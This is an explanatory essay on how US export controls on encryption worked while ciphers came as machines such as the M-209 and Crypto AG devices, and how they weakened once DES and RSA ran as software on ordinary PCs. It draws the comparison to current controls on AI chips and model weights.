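# How encryption's move from hardware to software undid export control, and what that implies for AI chips

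## What export control does and what is being compared

Export control is a legal requirement to get a government's permission before sending goods, software or technical information abroad or to foreign persons. During the Cold War and for about a decade after it, the United States applied strict export controls to encryption, the scrambling of messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. The controls worked fairly well while encryption came in machines and chips from a few suppliers. They became less effective once ordinary computers could run strong encryption software that anyone could copy, and in 2000 the government lifted most of them.

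The US government now requires licences to export the most capable AI chips, the processors on which developers build and run advanced AI. Few firms can make these chips, and the most advanced AI still needs them in great numbers. This looks much like encryption before it moved from hardware to software. Whether the comparison holds depends on what made encryption controllable and which parts of AI share those features.

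### Encryption and key length

A cipher is a procedure for turning a readable message into an unreadable one and back again. The key is a secret number that determines how the procedure runs. In a simple cipher, the key could be the number of places each letter moves forward in the alphabet, so with a key of 3, CAT becomes FDW. An eavesdropper who knows the procedure but not the key can recover the message by trying at most 25 keys. With a well-designed modern cipher, the eavesdropper has no better method than trying keys, and there are far too many to try.

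Computers store keys in bits, each a 0 or a 1. A key of n bits can take 2^n values, so each added bit doubles the work of trying every key. Three bits allow 8 keys, and 40 bits allow about 1.1 trillion, which was too few to keep a message safe. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study by an advisory body of the US National Academies, reports that in January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke a 40-bit message in 8 days. The student used one graphics computer that cost $83,000 and tested about 830,000 keys a second. Trying every key at that rate would take about 15 days. DES, the 56-bit cipher that the US government adopted as a standard in 1977, has 65,536 times as many keys, so the same computer would have needed about 2,700 years to try them all.

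Key length was a single number that officials could write into export rules, and in the 1990s they set one limit at 40 bits. Key length is a fair measure of a cipher's strength only if the cipher has no flaw that lets an attacker avoid searching for the key, as Diffie and Landau (2005) note in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*.

### How an export licence works

Most controlled trade is in dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. An exporter checks whether the combination of item, destination and buyer requires a licence and, if it does, applies to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021), a study for the US Congress, describes the review process. Within nine days the Commerce Department must grant the application, give notice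 of a denial, return it, ask for more information or refer it to other departments, chiefly State, Defense and Energy. Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal, and any that don't respond are treated as having no objection. If they disagree, the case moves up through three committees, the highest made up of cabinet secretaries, and can then go to the President. The committees must finish within 90 days of the application's registration. Anyone who breaks the rules risks up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each criminal violation.

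A licence usually comes with conditions. An arms exporter names the product, the foreign recipient and the end use, and must write the restrictions, such as a ban on re-export, into the sales contract. If the recipient breaks them, American courts can impose fines or seize assets in the United States. Officials can refuse all further exports or press the foreign government to act, and the exporter can sue for breach of contract. All of these remedies require an identifiable shipment and buyer. The National Research Council called them "cumbersome, uncertain, and slow", but noted that officials did use them.

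Export control covers information as well as physical goods. Under current rules, releasing controlled technology or source code (a program in the form people write and read) to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export. A company needs a licence to do this if sending the same material to that person's home country would need one.

### The Munitions List and the Commerce Control List

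The United States keeps two main lists of controlled goods, and the export rules for encryption depended heavily on which list applied. The State Department runs the Munitions List, which covers arms. The Commerce Department runs the Commerce Control List, which covers dual-use goods and has looser rules. The table shows the differences the National Research Council found in 1996.

| | Munitions List | Commerce Control List |
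|---|---|---|
| What puts an item on the list | An "inherently military" character, in broad categories | Specific performance figures |
| Form of permission | Prior approval, generally for an individual export | Often a general licence, with no prior approval |
| Time limit for a decision | None | 120 days |
| Grounds for refusal | Very general, such as the national interest | Specific, such as likely diversion to a banned country |
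| Review by a judge | No | Yes |
| Periodic review of the list | No | Yes |
| Availability of the same good from abroad | State may weigh it or ignore it | Commerce must weigh it |

Waiting weeks or months for an individual licence was a burden for commercial sellers. Diffie and Landau point out that sellers also had to identify the final customer. Much of commerce runs through resellers, who may not know who the buyers are or may not want to tell their supplier. A firm that sold cipher machines to foreign ministries could name its customers without much trouble, but one that sold word processors through shops could not.

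The last row of the table, on foreign availability, matters most for what follows. In export law, a good has "foreign availability" when buyers can get a comparable one from outside the United States in sufficient quantity to make the American control pointless. If the government then refuses an export, the American firm loses the sale and the buyer gets the good elsewhere. Congress began asking officials to take this into account in 1969, but only for dual-use goods. Munitions law contained no such duty, so officials could block an export they judged militarily unwise even when the buyer would have the same equipment from another country a month later. Encryption did not gain the protection when President Clinton moved it to the Commerce list in 1996, because his order *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996) removed the duty for the transferred products and let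 the Commerce Secretary decide whether to consider foreign availability.

Encryption was also harder to sort between the lists than most technology. Officials tried to separate military from civilian ciphers by strength, but Diffie and Landau object that a system good enough to protect a billion-dollar bank transfer is indistinguishable from one good enough for a top-secret message. AI chips, now on the Commerce list, raise a similar problem because a hospital and an army can use the same processor.

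### AI chips, training compute, inference and weights

An AI chip is a processor built for the large parallel calculations of AI, such as Nvidia's H100. AI chips descend from graphics chips, which researchers began using to train AI systems at scale around 2010 to 2012. Developers wire thousands of AI chips together in data centres. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) calculates that a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding power for networking, storage and cooling.

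Training is how a model learns from data, and training compute is the total number of operations this takes. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. If a chip performs 10^15 operations a second, then 10,000 such chips running without pause for 100 days perform about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer with a tenth of the chips needs 1,000 days for the same run, so the number of chips matters as well as their quality.

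Inference means running a trained model to get answers from it. Running one copy of a large model takes far less hardware than training it, perhaps a few dozen chips by Sastry and colleagues' 2024 estimate. Serving many users at once takes thousands of chips, so a company's inference can consume more computing power in total than its training.

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, stored in a file. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training. Some developers publish the file for anyone to download, and their models are called open-weight. Others keep the weights and let users reach the model over a network, which is called a hosted model.

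### Four properties of a controllable good

The Wassenaar Arrangement (2018), a group of some forty states that coordinate export controls, asks its members to consider three things when deciding which goods to list: foreign availability, whether they can control the export effectively, and whether they can specify the item clearly and objectively. For AI, Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can regulate computing power because it is detectable and quantifiable, because its owners can exclude other users, and because its supply chain is very concentrated. A comparison that also covers cipher machines and software needs slightly different criteria. It rests mainly on four properties: few suppliers, a physical form that officials can count and inspect, a high cost of copying, and no ordinary substitute.

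The number of suppliers matters because an export control acts on the seller. If only three firms in the world make a good, officials have three firms to supervise, and a buyer whom all three must refuse cannot buy it elsewhere. If some of those firms are in allied countries, the allies have to apply matching rules, as the United States and its partners did during the Cold War through a joint committee, COCOM.

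A licence for fifty machines can be enforced because a customs officer can open the crates and count them, and an inspector can visit the buyer a year later and count again. The National Research Council judged that governments could control encryption hardware in roughly the same way as conventional arms. Software was harder to control because a floppy disk holding a cipher looked like any other disk, and the program could also be sent abroad over a telephone line.

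The harm a leak does depends on how easily the item can be copied. Suppose one item in every hundred gets past the control. If the items are machines, the smuggler's customer gets one machine for every hundred made and must take the risk again to get another. If the item is a program, the first leaked copy can supply everyone who wants one, because further copies cost almost nothing to make and lose no quality. A control on machines can therefore work despite some smuggling, but a control meant to keep a program out of a country altogether fails at the first leak.

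Substitutes and rival suppliers pose separate problems for export control. A rival supplier makes the controlled good somewhere else, while a substitute is a different, uncontrolled good that does the same job. Even if officials had closed every foreign cipher-machine factory, export control would still have failed if an office could encrypt just as well with the computer it had bought for its accounts. Controlling a substitute like that may mean controlling ordinary commerce.

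These properties come in degrees, and a good can have some of them without the others. They affect whether a control can work, but not whether it is worth the lost trade. The following sections examine how far each property applies to cipher machines, encryption software, AI chips and model weights.

### Two senses of "effective"

People who disagree about whether an export control worked are often asking different questions. One is whether it denied a capability to determined buyers who had money, skill and a strong reason to get it. Another is whether it slowed general use of the capability among people who would use it if it came built into the products they already buy, but who would not go looking for it.

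After discussions with senior officials, the National Research Council concluded that encryption export controls existed "to delay the spread" of strong cryptography and its use around the world. Intelligence officials accepted that their ability to read foreign communications would shrink in the long run whatever they did. The Council also identified a purpose beyond delay. Each export application gave the government a detailed look at a commercial product and a chance to influence its design.

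Delay was useful because equipment that monitors large volumes of traffic must decide in a fraction of a second whether a message is worth recording. Diffie and Landau explain that encryption marks a message as interesting when few people use it, but when many do, even weakly, the interceptor's disks fill with material that nobody can sort. An intelligence agency could therefore benefit from low general use of encryption even when its most capable targets had excellent ciphers.

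In the debate of the mid-1990s, supporters and critics of the controls relied on different senses of the two. Supporters pointed out that much intercepted traffic was still unencrypted. Critics cited a survey by Trusted Information Systems, a security company, which counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. The National Research Council found merit in both positions. Major powers used their own ciphers, which were for practical purposes unbreakable and beyond the reach of American export rules. But the Council thought the controls had noticeably slowed the use of encryption worldwide, because American products dominated the market and few foreign firms offered software with encryption built in.

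It is harder to judge how much of the delay the controls caused. Americans could legally use any cipher at home, and most used none, so some of the low use abroad was probably due to indifference. But American use is not a clean baseline, because the controls also limited encryption inside the United States. Many vendors sold the weaker, exportable product at home too, to avoid the expense of separate domestic and foreign versions.

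Export controls on AI chips could likewise fail in one sense and succeed in the other. A determined government might gather enough chips, by smuggling or other means, to train one advanced model, and denial would then have failed. But its companies could still lack the many more chips needed to run that model for millions of users, so the control would still be slowing general use.

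## How controls worked when encryption came in machines

For about thirty years after the Second World War, nearly all buyers of encryption were governments, and they bought it as machines. Diffie and Landau describe a small number of companies that made cipher equipment and sold it mainly to states with no cipher industry of their own. Commercial firms also made most of the American government's equipment, but under exclusive contract. A foreign ministry therefore had few suppliers to choose from.

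### The M-209 and who could build it

Boris Hagelin, a Swedish engineer, owned one of those suppliers. According to a draft history from the NSA, the American agency that makes and breaks codes, the firm's turning point came in 1934, when the French general staff wanted a pocket-sized cipher machine that printed its output so that one man could work it. France ordered 5,000 a year later. In 1940 Hagelin left for the United States with the blueprints and two of the machines. The US Army adopted an improved version and named it the M-209.

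*The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), a Washington Post investigation, describes the M-209 as an eight-pound metal box about the size of a thick book. For each letter of a message, a soldier turned a dial to that letter and pushed down a crank, and the machine printed a different letter on a strip of paper. A signals officer then sent the result in Morse code, and the recipient reversed the process on a machine with the same settings.

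The M-209 contained six wheels fitted with small pins, which the operators set in advance. At each turn of the crank, the pins then in position determined a number, and the machine shifted the letter by that many places against a reversed alphabet before the wheels moved on by one position. The machine therefore used a version of the simple alphabet-shift cipher in which the shift changed with every letter. The wheels had 26, 25, 23, 21, 19 and 17 positions. No two of those numbers share a factor, so all six wheels returned to their starting point together only after 26 × 25 × 23 × 21 × 19 × 17 = 101,405,850 letters. *M-209 (CSP-1500)*, on jproc.ca, gives the same figure for the length of the sequence.

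The M-209's long sequence did not make it strong. Miller writes that the Army assumed nearly any opponent could break an M-209 message with some hours of work. That would not have been acceptable for an ambassador's reports, but it was for orders about troop movements, since a field device had to protect a message for 48 hours at most, according to NSA's *Who Came Up With This Idea?*

Smith-Corona, a typewriter company in New York State, made the M-209 in the United States. From 1942 it produced 400 machines a day, by the NSA's account, and more than 140,000 in all. A typewriter factory already had the tools and workers to make small metal parts accurately and in quantity. Any industrial country had factories of that kind, and France had made Hagelin's machines before the war, so other countries could have copied the M-209. But a country needed more than the blueprints to encrypt messages.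 Each machine took metal and labour to build and cost $64, according to jproc.ca, and a country without light engineering had to import it.

The Cold War and the break-up of the colonial empires brought in dozens of new states as customers, according to the NSA's history, though Hagelin had expected peace to end the business. Many of these states had armies and embassies to keep in touch with but no cipher-makers at home.

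### One sale from licence to re-export

Until 1983 every export of encryption from the United States needed its own licence from the State Department. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996) describes how the arms rules worked in the last years that they governed encryption. Suppose an American firm under such rules wants to sell thirty cipher machines to the foreign ministry of a country that makes none.

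The firm first applies for the licence, naming the model, the ministry and the purpose. The State Department's officials judge a finished product. If they approve a weak model, the ministry receives that model and can't make it stronger without engineers and a workshop. The firm can't avoid the application by sending a kit, because the rules also cover assemblies, modules and components.

The licence and the sales contract both name the ministry as the end user. This limits who can use the encryption somewhat, because only the people who hold the machines can use them. Thirty machines can serve only thirty embassies, so a ministry that asks for three hundred has to explain why.

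Every shipment of goods on the Munitions List required an export declaration. Customs officers could compare the declaration with the licence, and both with the crates. They wouldn't catch every false description, but a smuggler had to get a heavy object past them each time.

After delivery, the ban on re-export depends largely on the ministry needing the machines itself, since passing ten to a neighbouring state would leave ten of its embassies without. The American firm also has a reason to keep watch, because it faces penalties if it fails to take reasonable steps to enforce the contract. The US government has less power over the ministry than over the firm. The Council noted that fines are hard to recover from a foreign buyer with no assets in the United States, and a court case against a foreign government would be harder still. Refusing further exports is a more practical threat, because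 the ministry will need repairs, spare parts and more machines.

### COCOM and the neutral suppliers

An American refusal achieved little if the ministry could place the same order in West Germany, where Siemens also made cipher machines. COCOM, the Western allies' joint committee, existed to prevent this. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of COCOM in the Texas National Security Review, describes it as an informal body, set up in 1949, whose members included the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. Their representatives met regularly in Paris to agree on lists of goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc, and a related body did the same for China. Cipher equipment was on the lists. COCOM had no treaty, and each government applied the lists through its own licensing. Sales between members were easier but, as Diffie and Landau note, still needed a burdensome approval.

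COCOM was poorly suited to controlling encryption, however, because a manufacturer could avoid its rules by operating from a country outside the committee. Hagelin worked first from Sweden and then from Switzerland, both neutral countries that were not members. He moved his development work to the Swiss town of Zug in 1948 because a Swedish law allowed the government to take over inventions it needed for defence, and the rest of the firm followed in 1959.

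COCOM's controls also covered too few countries for American intelligence. They withheld goods from communist states, but the code-breakers wanted to read the messages of Egypt, Iran and Indonesia as well, and even those of NATO members such as Italy and Turkey. The allies on the committee could hardly agree to deny good ciphers to one another.

How much COCOM achieved, even against the Soviet Union, is uncertain. *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites a 1978 estimate by Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export-control work, that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. But it also says the inefficiency of the Soviet economy was perhaps the more important cause, and describes how a Japanese and a Norwegian firm broke the rules to sell the Soviets advanced milling machinery. This evidence does not cover encryption, where COCOM had less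 to withhold because the Soviet Union already made its own strong ciphers.

### The secret ownership of Crypto AG

American intelligence dealt with Hagelin privately. In the early 1950s he developed a new machine, the CX-52, whose irregular movement briefly defeated American code-breakers. Miller reports that Hagelin and the American cryptologist William Friedman agreed over dinner at a Washington club in 1951 that the firm would sell its most sophisticated models only to countries the United States approved, and older, weaker models to the rest. In return Hagelin would receive up to $700,000 for lost sales. He also liked the United States and hoped for more American orders, and officials hinted that they could ruin his market by selling surplus M-209s.

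The arrangement served much the same purpose as an export licence, but it was a private agreement with a foreign seller who was not subject to American law. In 1960 the CIA paid a further $855,000 to renew the agreement.

Electronics then allowed the agencies to help design the machines as well as choose who got the good ones. Hagelin's firm, by now called Crypto AG, had built its business on mechanical machines and needed outside help with circuits. An NSA analyst, Peter Jenks, saw that a circuit could produce a sequence that seemed random and endless but repeated at short intervals. In 1967 the firm brought out the H-460, an all-electronic machine whose inner workings the NSA had designed.

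If a machine's sequence of shifts repeats, an eavesdropper can cancel out the key. Suppose the sequence starts again after 10,000 letters. The first letter and the 10,001st then receive the same shift, k. If the letters are written as numbers p and q, the machine sends p + k and q + k. Subtracting one from the other gives p − q, which doesn't depend on k. With enough such pairs, the eavesdropper can use the regular patterns of ordinary language to recover both stretches of text. Miller reports that the NSA's changes sometimes cut a task from months to seconds.

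In June 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, agreed to buy Crypto AG outright for about $5.75 million. A law firm in Liechtenstein helped hide the owners. The company made secure versions of its products for friendly governments and rigged versions for the rest. Its sales rose from 15 million Swiss francs in 1970 to more than 51 million in 1975. At times, including in the 1980s, its machines accounted for roughly 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded.

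That last figure comes from internal CIA and BND histories whose writers regarded the operation as a triumph, and nobody outside the agencies has checked it. The central facts are better supported. *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, accepted the CIA history as authentic but found errors in its account of Switzerland. The committee also drew on Swiss files. From autumn 1993, Swiss intelligence had reliable information that foreign services owned the firm and that it exported devices with breakable encryption.

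Swiss officials could have learned this years earlier. In 1977 the firm's former head of research and development told the federal police that German and American intelligence owned the firm and that it built weaknesses into equipment for foreign buyers. The army's signals office wanted to examine a suspect machine but only got one in 1982, from a neighbouring state. A year later its specialists reported that they could neither prove nor rule out tampering, having found only that the circuits did not match the user documentation. An ordinary customer, with less expertise and no specific accusation to test, had little chance of settling the question.

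Crypto AG was an intelligence operation, not export control in the legal sense, so its results don't show that licensing worked, and they suggest that the Americans thought licensing was not enough. A licence officer can approve or refuse a sale by a firm in his own country, whereas the CIA and the BND could decide how a Swiss firm designed its products and who it sold them to. They also ran smear campaigns against its rivals. But the operation needed some of the same conditions that made licensing workable. If there had been dozens of comparable suppliers, or if buyers had been able to build or check their own equipment, controlling one firm would have given the agencies far less.

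### Buyers who made their own ciphers

The most important intelligence targets could do without the trade in encryption machines. In the early 1950s, by the CIA's own account, the Soviet Union, China and North Korea used systems that American code-breakers found almost impenetrable. The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG because they suspected its ties to the West. Export licensing could not affect their ciphers either, because no American firm supplied them.

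North Korea's place on that list shows that strong secrecy did not require advanced industry. A one-time pad is a list of random numbers, printed in two copies. The sender shifts each letter by the next number on the list, and both sides then destroy the page. The pad is unbreakable if used properly, and it needs no equipment beyond paper. But a courier must deliver as many random numbers as there will be letters to send, which is practical for a few embassies but not for a large army. Most governments bought machines because they were quick and convenient, and suppliers could withhold that convenience.

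### Control or lack of demand

Governments with no cipher industry did want to buy encryption machines. Hagelin was to be paid for sales he turned away, which makes sense only if he had buyers, and Crypto AG's revenue more than tripled in five years. Influence over supply probably did make a difference here, because the NSA could read the encryption these governments bought. That influence did not stop them from encrypting, and it may even have encouraged them to.

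Even so, the agencies were not responsible every time messages were readable or intelligence failed to arrive. Nigeria bought a large shipment of Crypto AG machines, but two years later the company's owners had still gained no intelligence from them. A company representative went to investigate and found the machines in a warehouse, still in their packaging.

Export controls had very little demand to restrain outside government. Foley (2019), in *Regulating Contested Reality*, a history of American encryption rules, finds that before the 1970s few people outside the state used encryption regularly, and hardly anyone noticed that the arms rules applied to it. Civilian products were little more than crude voice scramblers and manual methods of checking a caller's identity. Businesses could often manage without these. For example, a bank clerk might recognise a customer's voice, ring back on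 a known number or ask for the amount of the last cheque.

Low private use of encryption in these decades is therefore weak evidence that export control worked, since companies would have bought little under any rules. Their needs changed once they began connecting computers to one another. Computers exchanging payment orders can't recognize each other by voice, as people on the phone can, and Diffie and Landau regard encryption as indispensable for making such exchanges highly secure.

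## How ordinary computers came to run strong encryption

In the early 1970s, companies that moved money between computers had no public, tested cipher to protect the traffic. IBM had started a research project on encryption in the late 1960s partly for this reason, according to *The Data Encryption Standard* (1988) by Smid and Branstad of the National Bureau of Standards. In May 1973 the Bureau, which set computer standards for the federal government, publicly asked for a cipher to protect computer data. The replies showed plenty of interest but little expertise outside government. IBM submitted a design after a second request in August 1974, and the NSA evaluated it. The Bureau published the full design in March 1975 and adopted it as DES in January 1977.

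### A cipher meant for chips

The National Bureau of Standards' *Data Encryption Standard* (1977) required federal agencies to implement its cipher, DES, in "hardware (not software) technology". They could use a single chip, a set of simpler components or a small processor with its program fixed in read-only memory. An agency that wanted to run DES as a program on a general-purpose computer needed a waiver, unless the program was only for testing. The rule did not apply to private companies.

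Existing export controls could cover a cipher chip much as they covered a cipher machine, and the DES standard stated that the arms rules applied to DES devices and technical data about them. But the same document contained every step and table of the cipher, and a government office sold copies to the public.

Export rules may also have helped keep the key short. IBM's original version had a 128-bit key, according to the National Research Council. *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* (Schneier, 1996) cites the public summary of a 1978 Senate inquiry, which found that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was adequate. The Bureau held a workshop on lengthening the key. Smid and Branstad report that prospective users and sellers agreed a longer key would have cost little more, but thought 56 bits would be enough for 10 to 15 years. Some also worried that any change in length would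 make DES products impossible to export.

Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor, thought DES's 56-bit key was too short. In October 1975 he described a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, and estimated that it would cost $20 million. It would have tried every DES key in about 20 hours.

### How DES encrypts a block

DES encrypts 64 bits at a time, enough for eight characters of text. It first shuffles the bits into a fixed order and splits them into a left and a right half of 32 bits each. It then repeats the following round 16 times, using a different selection of key bits each time:

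1. Stretch the right half to 48 bits by using some of its bits twice.
2. Compare the result with 48 bits of the key, writing 1 where the two bits differ and 0 where they match.
3. Cut the 48 bits into eight groups of six, and use a fixed table for each group to replace its six bits with four.
4. Rearrange the resulting 32 bits in a fixed order.
5. Combine them with the left half by the rule in step 2. The result becomes the new right half, and the old right half becomes the new left half.

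After the last round, DES swaps the halves and reverses the opening shuffle. The recipient decrypts by running the same procedure with the key selections in reverse order.

The tables in step 3 supply much of the strength. The first table, for example, turns 011011 into 0101. The first and last bits, 01, select row 1, and the middle four, 1101, select column 13, where the entry is 5, or 0101 in binary. Without the tables, every bit of the output would be a sum of message bits and key bits, and an eavesdropper who knew some of the original text could solve for the key with ordinary algebra.

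This design suits a circuit well. Rearranging bits takes no calculation in a chip, because the designer runs each wire to a different place, and all eight tables can work at once. A general-purpose processor can do the same work, but more slowly, because it carries out instructions one after another and needs several to move a single bit. Programmers can avoid most of that work by storing tables whose entries already have their bits in the rearranged positions. Eight such tables take up 2 kilobytes of memory, and the processor then needs eight look-ups per round, or 128 per block.

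Schneier's measurements show how much slower DES was in software than on a dedicated chip. A DES chip that AMD sold in 1981 ran at 3 million clock ticks a second and encrypted 1.3 million bytes a second. That is about 18 ticks per eight-byte block, just over one for each of DES's 16 rounds. The 8088, the processor in IBM's first personal computer, ran at 4.7 million ticks a second and encrypted 370 blocks a second, or about 12,700 ticks per block.

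### Software speeds from 1981 to the mid-1990s

The table compares the speeds Schneier gives for DES in software with the speed of the fastest chip he lists by the same date. The years for the PCs are approximate.

| PC processor | Year | DES in software, bytes per second | DES chip | Chip speed, bytes per second | Chip's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8088, 4.7 MHz | 1981 | 3,000 | AMD Am9518 (1981) | 1.3 million | 440 times |
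| 80286, 6 MHz | 1984 | 8,800 | AMD AmZ8068 (1982) | 1.7 million | 190 times |
| 80386, 25 MHz | 1989 | 40,000 | Cryptech Cry12C102 (1989) | 2.8 million | 70 times |
| 80486, 66 MHz | 1992 | 344,000 | CE-Infosys SuperCrypt (1992) | 12.5 million | 36 times |

Software on a PC became more than 100 times faster in about eleven years. Some of the gain may have come from better-written programs, but most came from faster processors, which people were buying for other reasons.

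Dedicated encryption chips stayed faster than software. In 1993 VLSI Technology released a chip that encrypted 200 million bytes a second, nearly 600 times as fast as software running on an 80486. A telephone company encrypting a trunk line still had good reason to buy special hardware.

Most users had far less to encrypt. Even the 8088 could encrypt about 24,000 bits a second, while the modems that connected home computers to telephone lines in 1981 carried 300 or 1,200. Software was therefore fast enough from the start for messages sent by telephone, though at first it was too slow for large files. The 8088 would have taken nearly an hour to encrypt a 10-megabyte hard disk, but the 80486 could do it in about half a minute.

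In 1988, Smid and Branstad gave a similar top speed for a personal computer, 20,000 bits a second, and said that users often cared more about low cost than speed. A DES chip cost under $100 by then, and a board that added encryption to a PC cost under $1,000. Some vendors gave DES software away.

### Official acceptance of software

Programmers were writing DES in software before the government approved it in that form. Byte (1979), a magazine for computer hobbyists, ran a two-part article by R. V. Meushaw on programming the cipher for the KIM-1, a small computer sold as a bare circuit board. The Bureau itself gave out DES source code in two programming languages for testing.

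Some federal officials used the software too. GAO's *Privacy Data* (1987), a guide from the US Congress's audit agency, gave its auditors a DES program in C for protecting personal records. It said that a correct program produced the same encrypted text as a chip and gave "the same degree of protection". It also warned that programmers could easily make mistakes when implementing DES, and that someone could secretly alter a program so that it only appeared to encrypt.

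The federal standard changed much later. The second edition, the National Bureau of Standards' *Data Encryption Standard* (1988), kept the hardware rule and the waiver. On 30 December 1993 the Bureau, since renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), issued the third edition, *Data Encryption Standard (DES)* (1993), which allowed software, hardware or any combination of them. It took effect in June 1994, though agencies could use it at once. By then hobbyists had known how to run DES on a home computer for more than fourteen years.

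The hardware rule had made government purchases easier to supervise, but it gave officials no information about the software in private use. By 1988 the Bureau had tested and approved 31 versions of DES in hardware or read-only memory. Smid and Branstad knew that many people and companies had also written software versions, but they did not know how many such versions existed.

### Public-key cryptography

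Even with fast software, people still had to share keys secretly. DES uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, so the sender and recipient must both have it before they can communicate. A government can send keys to its embassies by courier, but that is too slow for two strangers who want to exchange a message that afternoon. The number of keys also grows quickly. If each pair in a group of 1,000 people needs its own key, the group needs 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 keys.

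Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a solution in 1976. In public-key cryptography, each person has two related keys, one public and one private. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message to that person, but only the private key can decrypt it. A thousand people need only 1,000 pairs of keys, and nobody has to share a private key.

Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology soon devised a practical version, called RSA after their initials. In a small example, the recipient picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get 33. She publishes 33 together with a second number, 3. To send her the number 4, the sender raises it to the power of the second number (4^3 = 64), divides the result by 33 and sends the remainder, 31.

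The recipient's private number is 7. She calculates 31^7, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which is the original message. To find her private number, she first subtracted 1 from each of her primes and multiplied the results, which gave 2 × 10 = 20. She then looked for a number that, when multiplied by the public 3 and divided by 20, leaves a remainder of 1. The number 7 works because 3 × 7 = 21.

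An eavesdropper who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can do the same calculation and find the private number. Anyone can factor 33, but real RSA keys use a product hundreds of digits long. A computer can multiply two large primes in a tiny fraction of a second, while nobody has published a practical way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from a large enough product.

Public-key cryptography removed the need to deliver secret keys by hand. People still had to make sure a public key belonged to the right person, because an impostor could publish his own key under someone else's name and read the messages meant for that person. They could check by reading the key over the telephone or asking a mutual acquaintance, and an eavesdropper would learn nothing useful.

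### A 10-kilobyte message in 1991

RSA is much slower than DES, so practical systems use both. The sender's computer picks a random DES key, encrypts the message with it, and then encrypts only that key with the recipient's public key. GAO reported in 1987 that some observers expected such a combination, with DES for the data and another system for the keys.

Suppose someone in 1991 wants to encrypt a 10-kilobyte message, about five pages of text, on a PC with a 25 MHz 80386 processor. The message fills 1,250 DES blocks of 8 bytes each. At 5,000 blocks a second, encrypting them takes a quarter of a second.

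The public-key step takes a little longer. Schneier gives 0.08 seconds for one RSA encryption with a 1,024-bit key on a SPARC II, a Sun workstation. Sun-type workstations ran DES about five or six times as fast as the 80386, which suggests a little under half a second on the PC. This estimate is rough because RSA depends on multiplication and DES on table look-ups, and the workstation's speed advantage may have been different for multiplication.

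Altogether, encryption takes about three-quarters of a second. Sending the message at 2,400 bits a second, a common modem speed for home users at the time, takes 33 seconds. Even if the RSA estimate is too low by a factor of three, the sender would barely notice the delay.

Decryption is slower because the private number is much larger than the public one. By the same scaling, recovering the DES key takes the recipient five or six seconds, though Schneier describes a shortcut for people who keep the original primes. The recipient does this only once per message, however long the message is. Using RSA for the whole text would require about 80 operations, taking over half a minute to encrypt and more than six minutes to decrypt.

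### The cost to the user and the cost to the attacker

A computer could protect a message with so little effort because encrypting it takes far less work than breaking the encryption. The user knows the key and runs the cipher once for each block, while an attacker has to run it for one possible key after another and can expect to try about half of them. The 80386 in the example encrypts the whole message in a quarter of a second. If the same PC tried 5,000 DES keys a second, it would need about 228,000 years on average to find the key.

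A richer attacker could do far better, as Hellman's proposed machine shows, but the user could respond with a longer key, which took very little extra computation. Schneier's *Blowfish Speed Comparison* lists how many clock cycles different ciphers needed to encrypt each byte on a Pentium, a PC processor of the mid-1990s. DES took 45, and IDEA, which has a 128-bit key, took 50. For 11 percent more work, the user got 2^72 (about 5 × 10^21) times as many possible keys. Hellman's machine would have needed about 10^19 years to try them all at its original speed. Blowfish, a free cipher that accepts even longer keys, took only 18 cycles per byte, so a longer key didn't have to slow the user down.

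Faster computers help the user more than the attacker. If computers become 1,000 times faster, the attacker can search keys about ten bits longer in the same time. The user can cancel that gain by adding ten bits to the key, and the user's computer is also 1,000 times faster.

RSA differs because an attacker factors the public number instead of trying keys one by one. Each added bit makes factoring harder but does not double the work, so a public key must be much longer than a DES key for the same strength. Diffie and Landau, in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*, equate a 64-bit key for an ordinary cipher with a public key of roughly 650 bits. The user still has a large advantage over the attacker. On the SPARC II, doubling the key from 512 to 1,024 bits raised decryption time from 0.16 to 0.93 seconds, while the work needed to factor it by the best published methods rose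 by a factor of millions.

Strong encryption needed little computing per message, barely more than weak encryption did. Export rules could make a firm shorten its keys, but a shortage of computing power would not. Any computer good enough for office work could also run a cipher that no government could break by trying every possible key.

### What remained to control

An ordinary computer needed a program to run strong encryption, and the programmer needed a good encryption method to put in it. In the late 1970s, the US government tried to stop such methods from being published. According to the National Research Council, an NSA employee unofficially warned an engineering society that a talk on public-key cryptography by Hellman's Stanford group could break the export laws. The researchers consulted the university's lawyers, and the talk went ahead. The NSA also imposed a secrecy order on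 a patent application by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, but the order was later lifted.

Diffie and Landau write that the government wanted the kind of legal power over cryptography that it claimed over atomic energy, where information could be secret from the moment someone thought of it. The NSA hoped that a study group of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on research. Instead, the group proposed that researchers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. They began doing so in 1980, and the NSA asked for only a few changes over the following years. By April 1991, the government was itself selling a 158-page survey of public-key cryptography (NIST 1991).

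Once the methods were public, encryption lost most of the properties that had made cipher machines controllable. Anyone who could program could supply it, officials could not count the copies in use, and it ran on computers that businesses everywhere already owned instead of on special machines.

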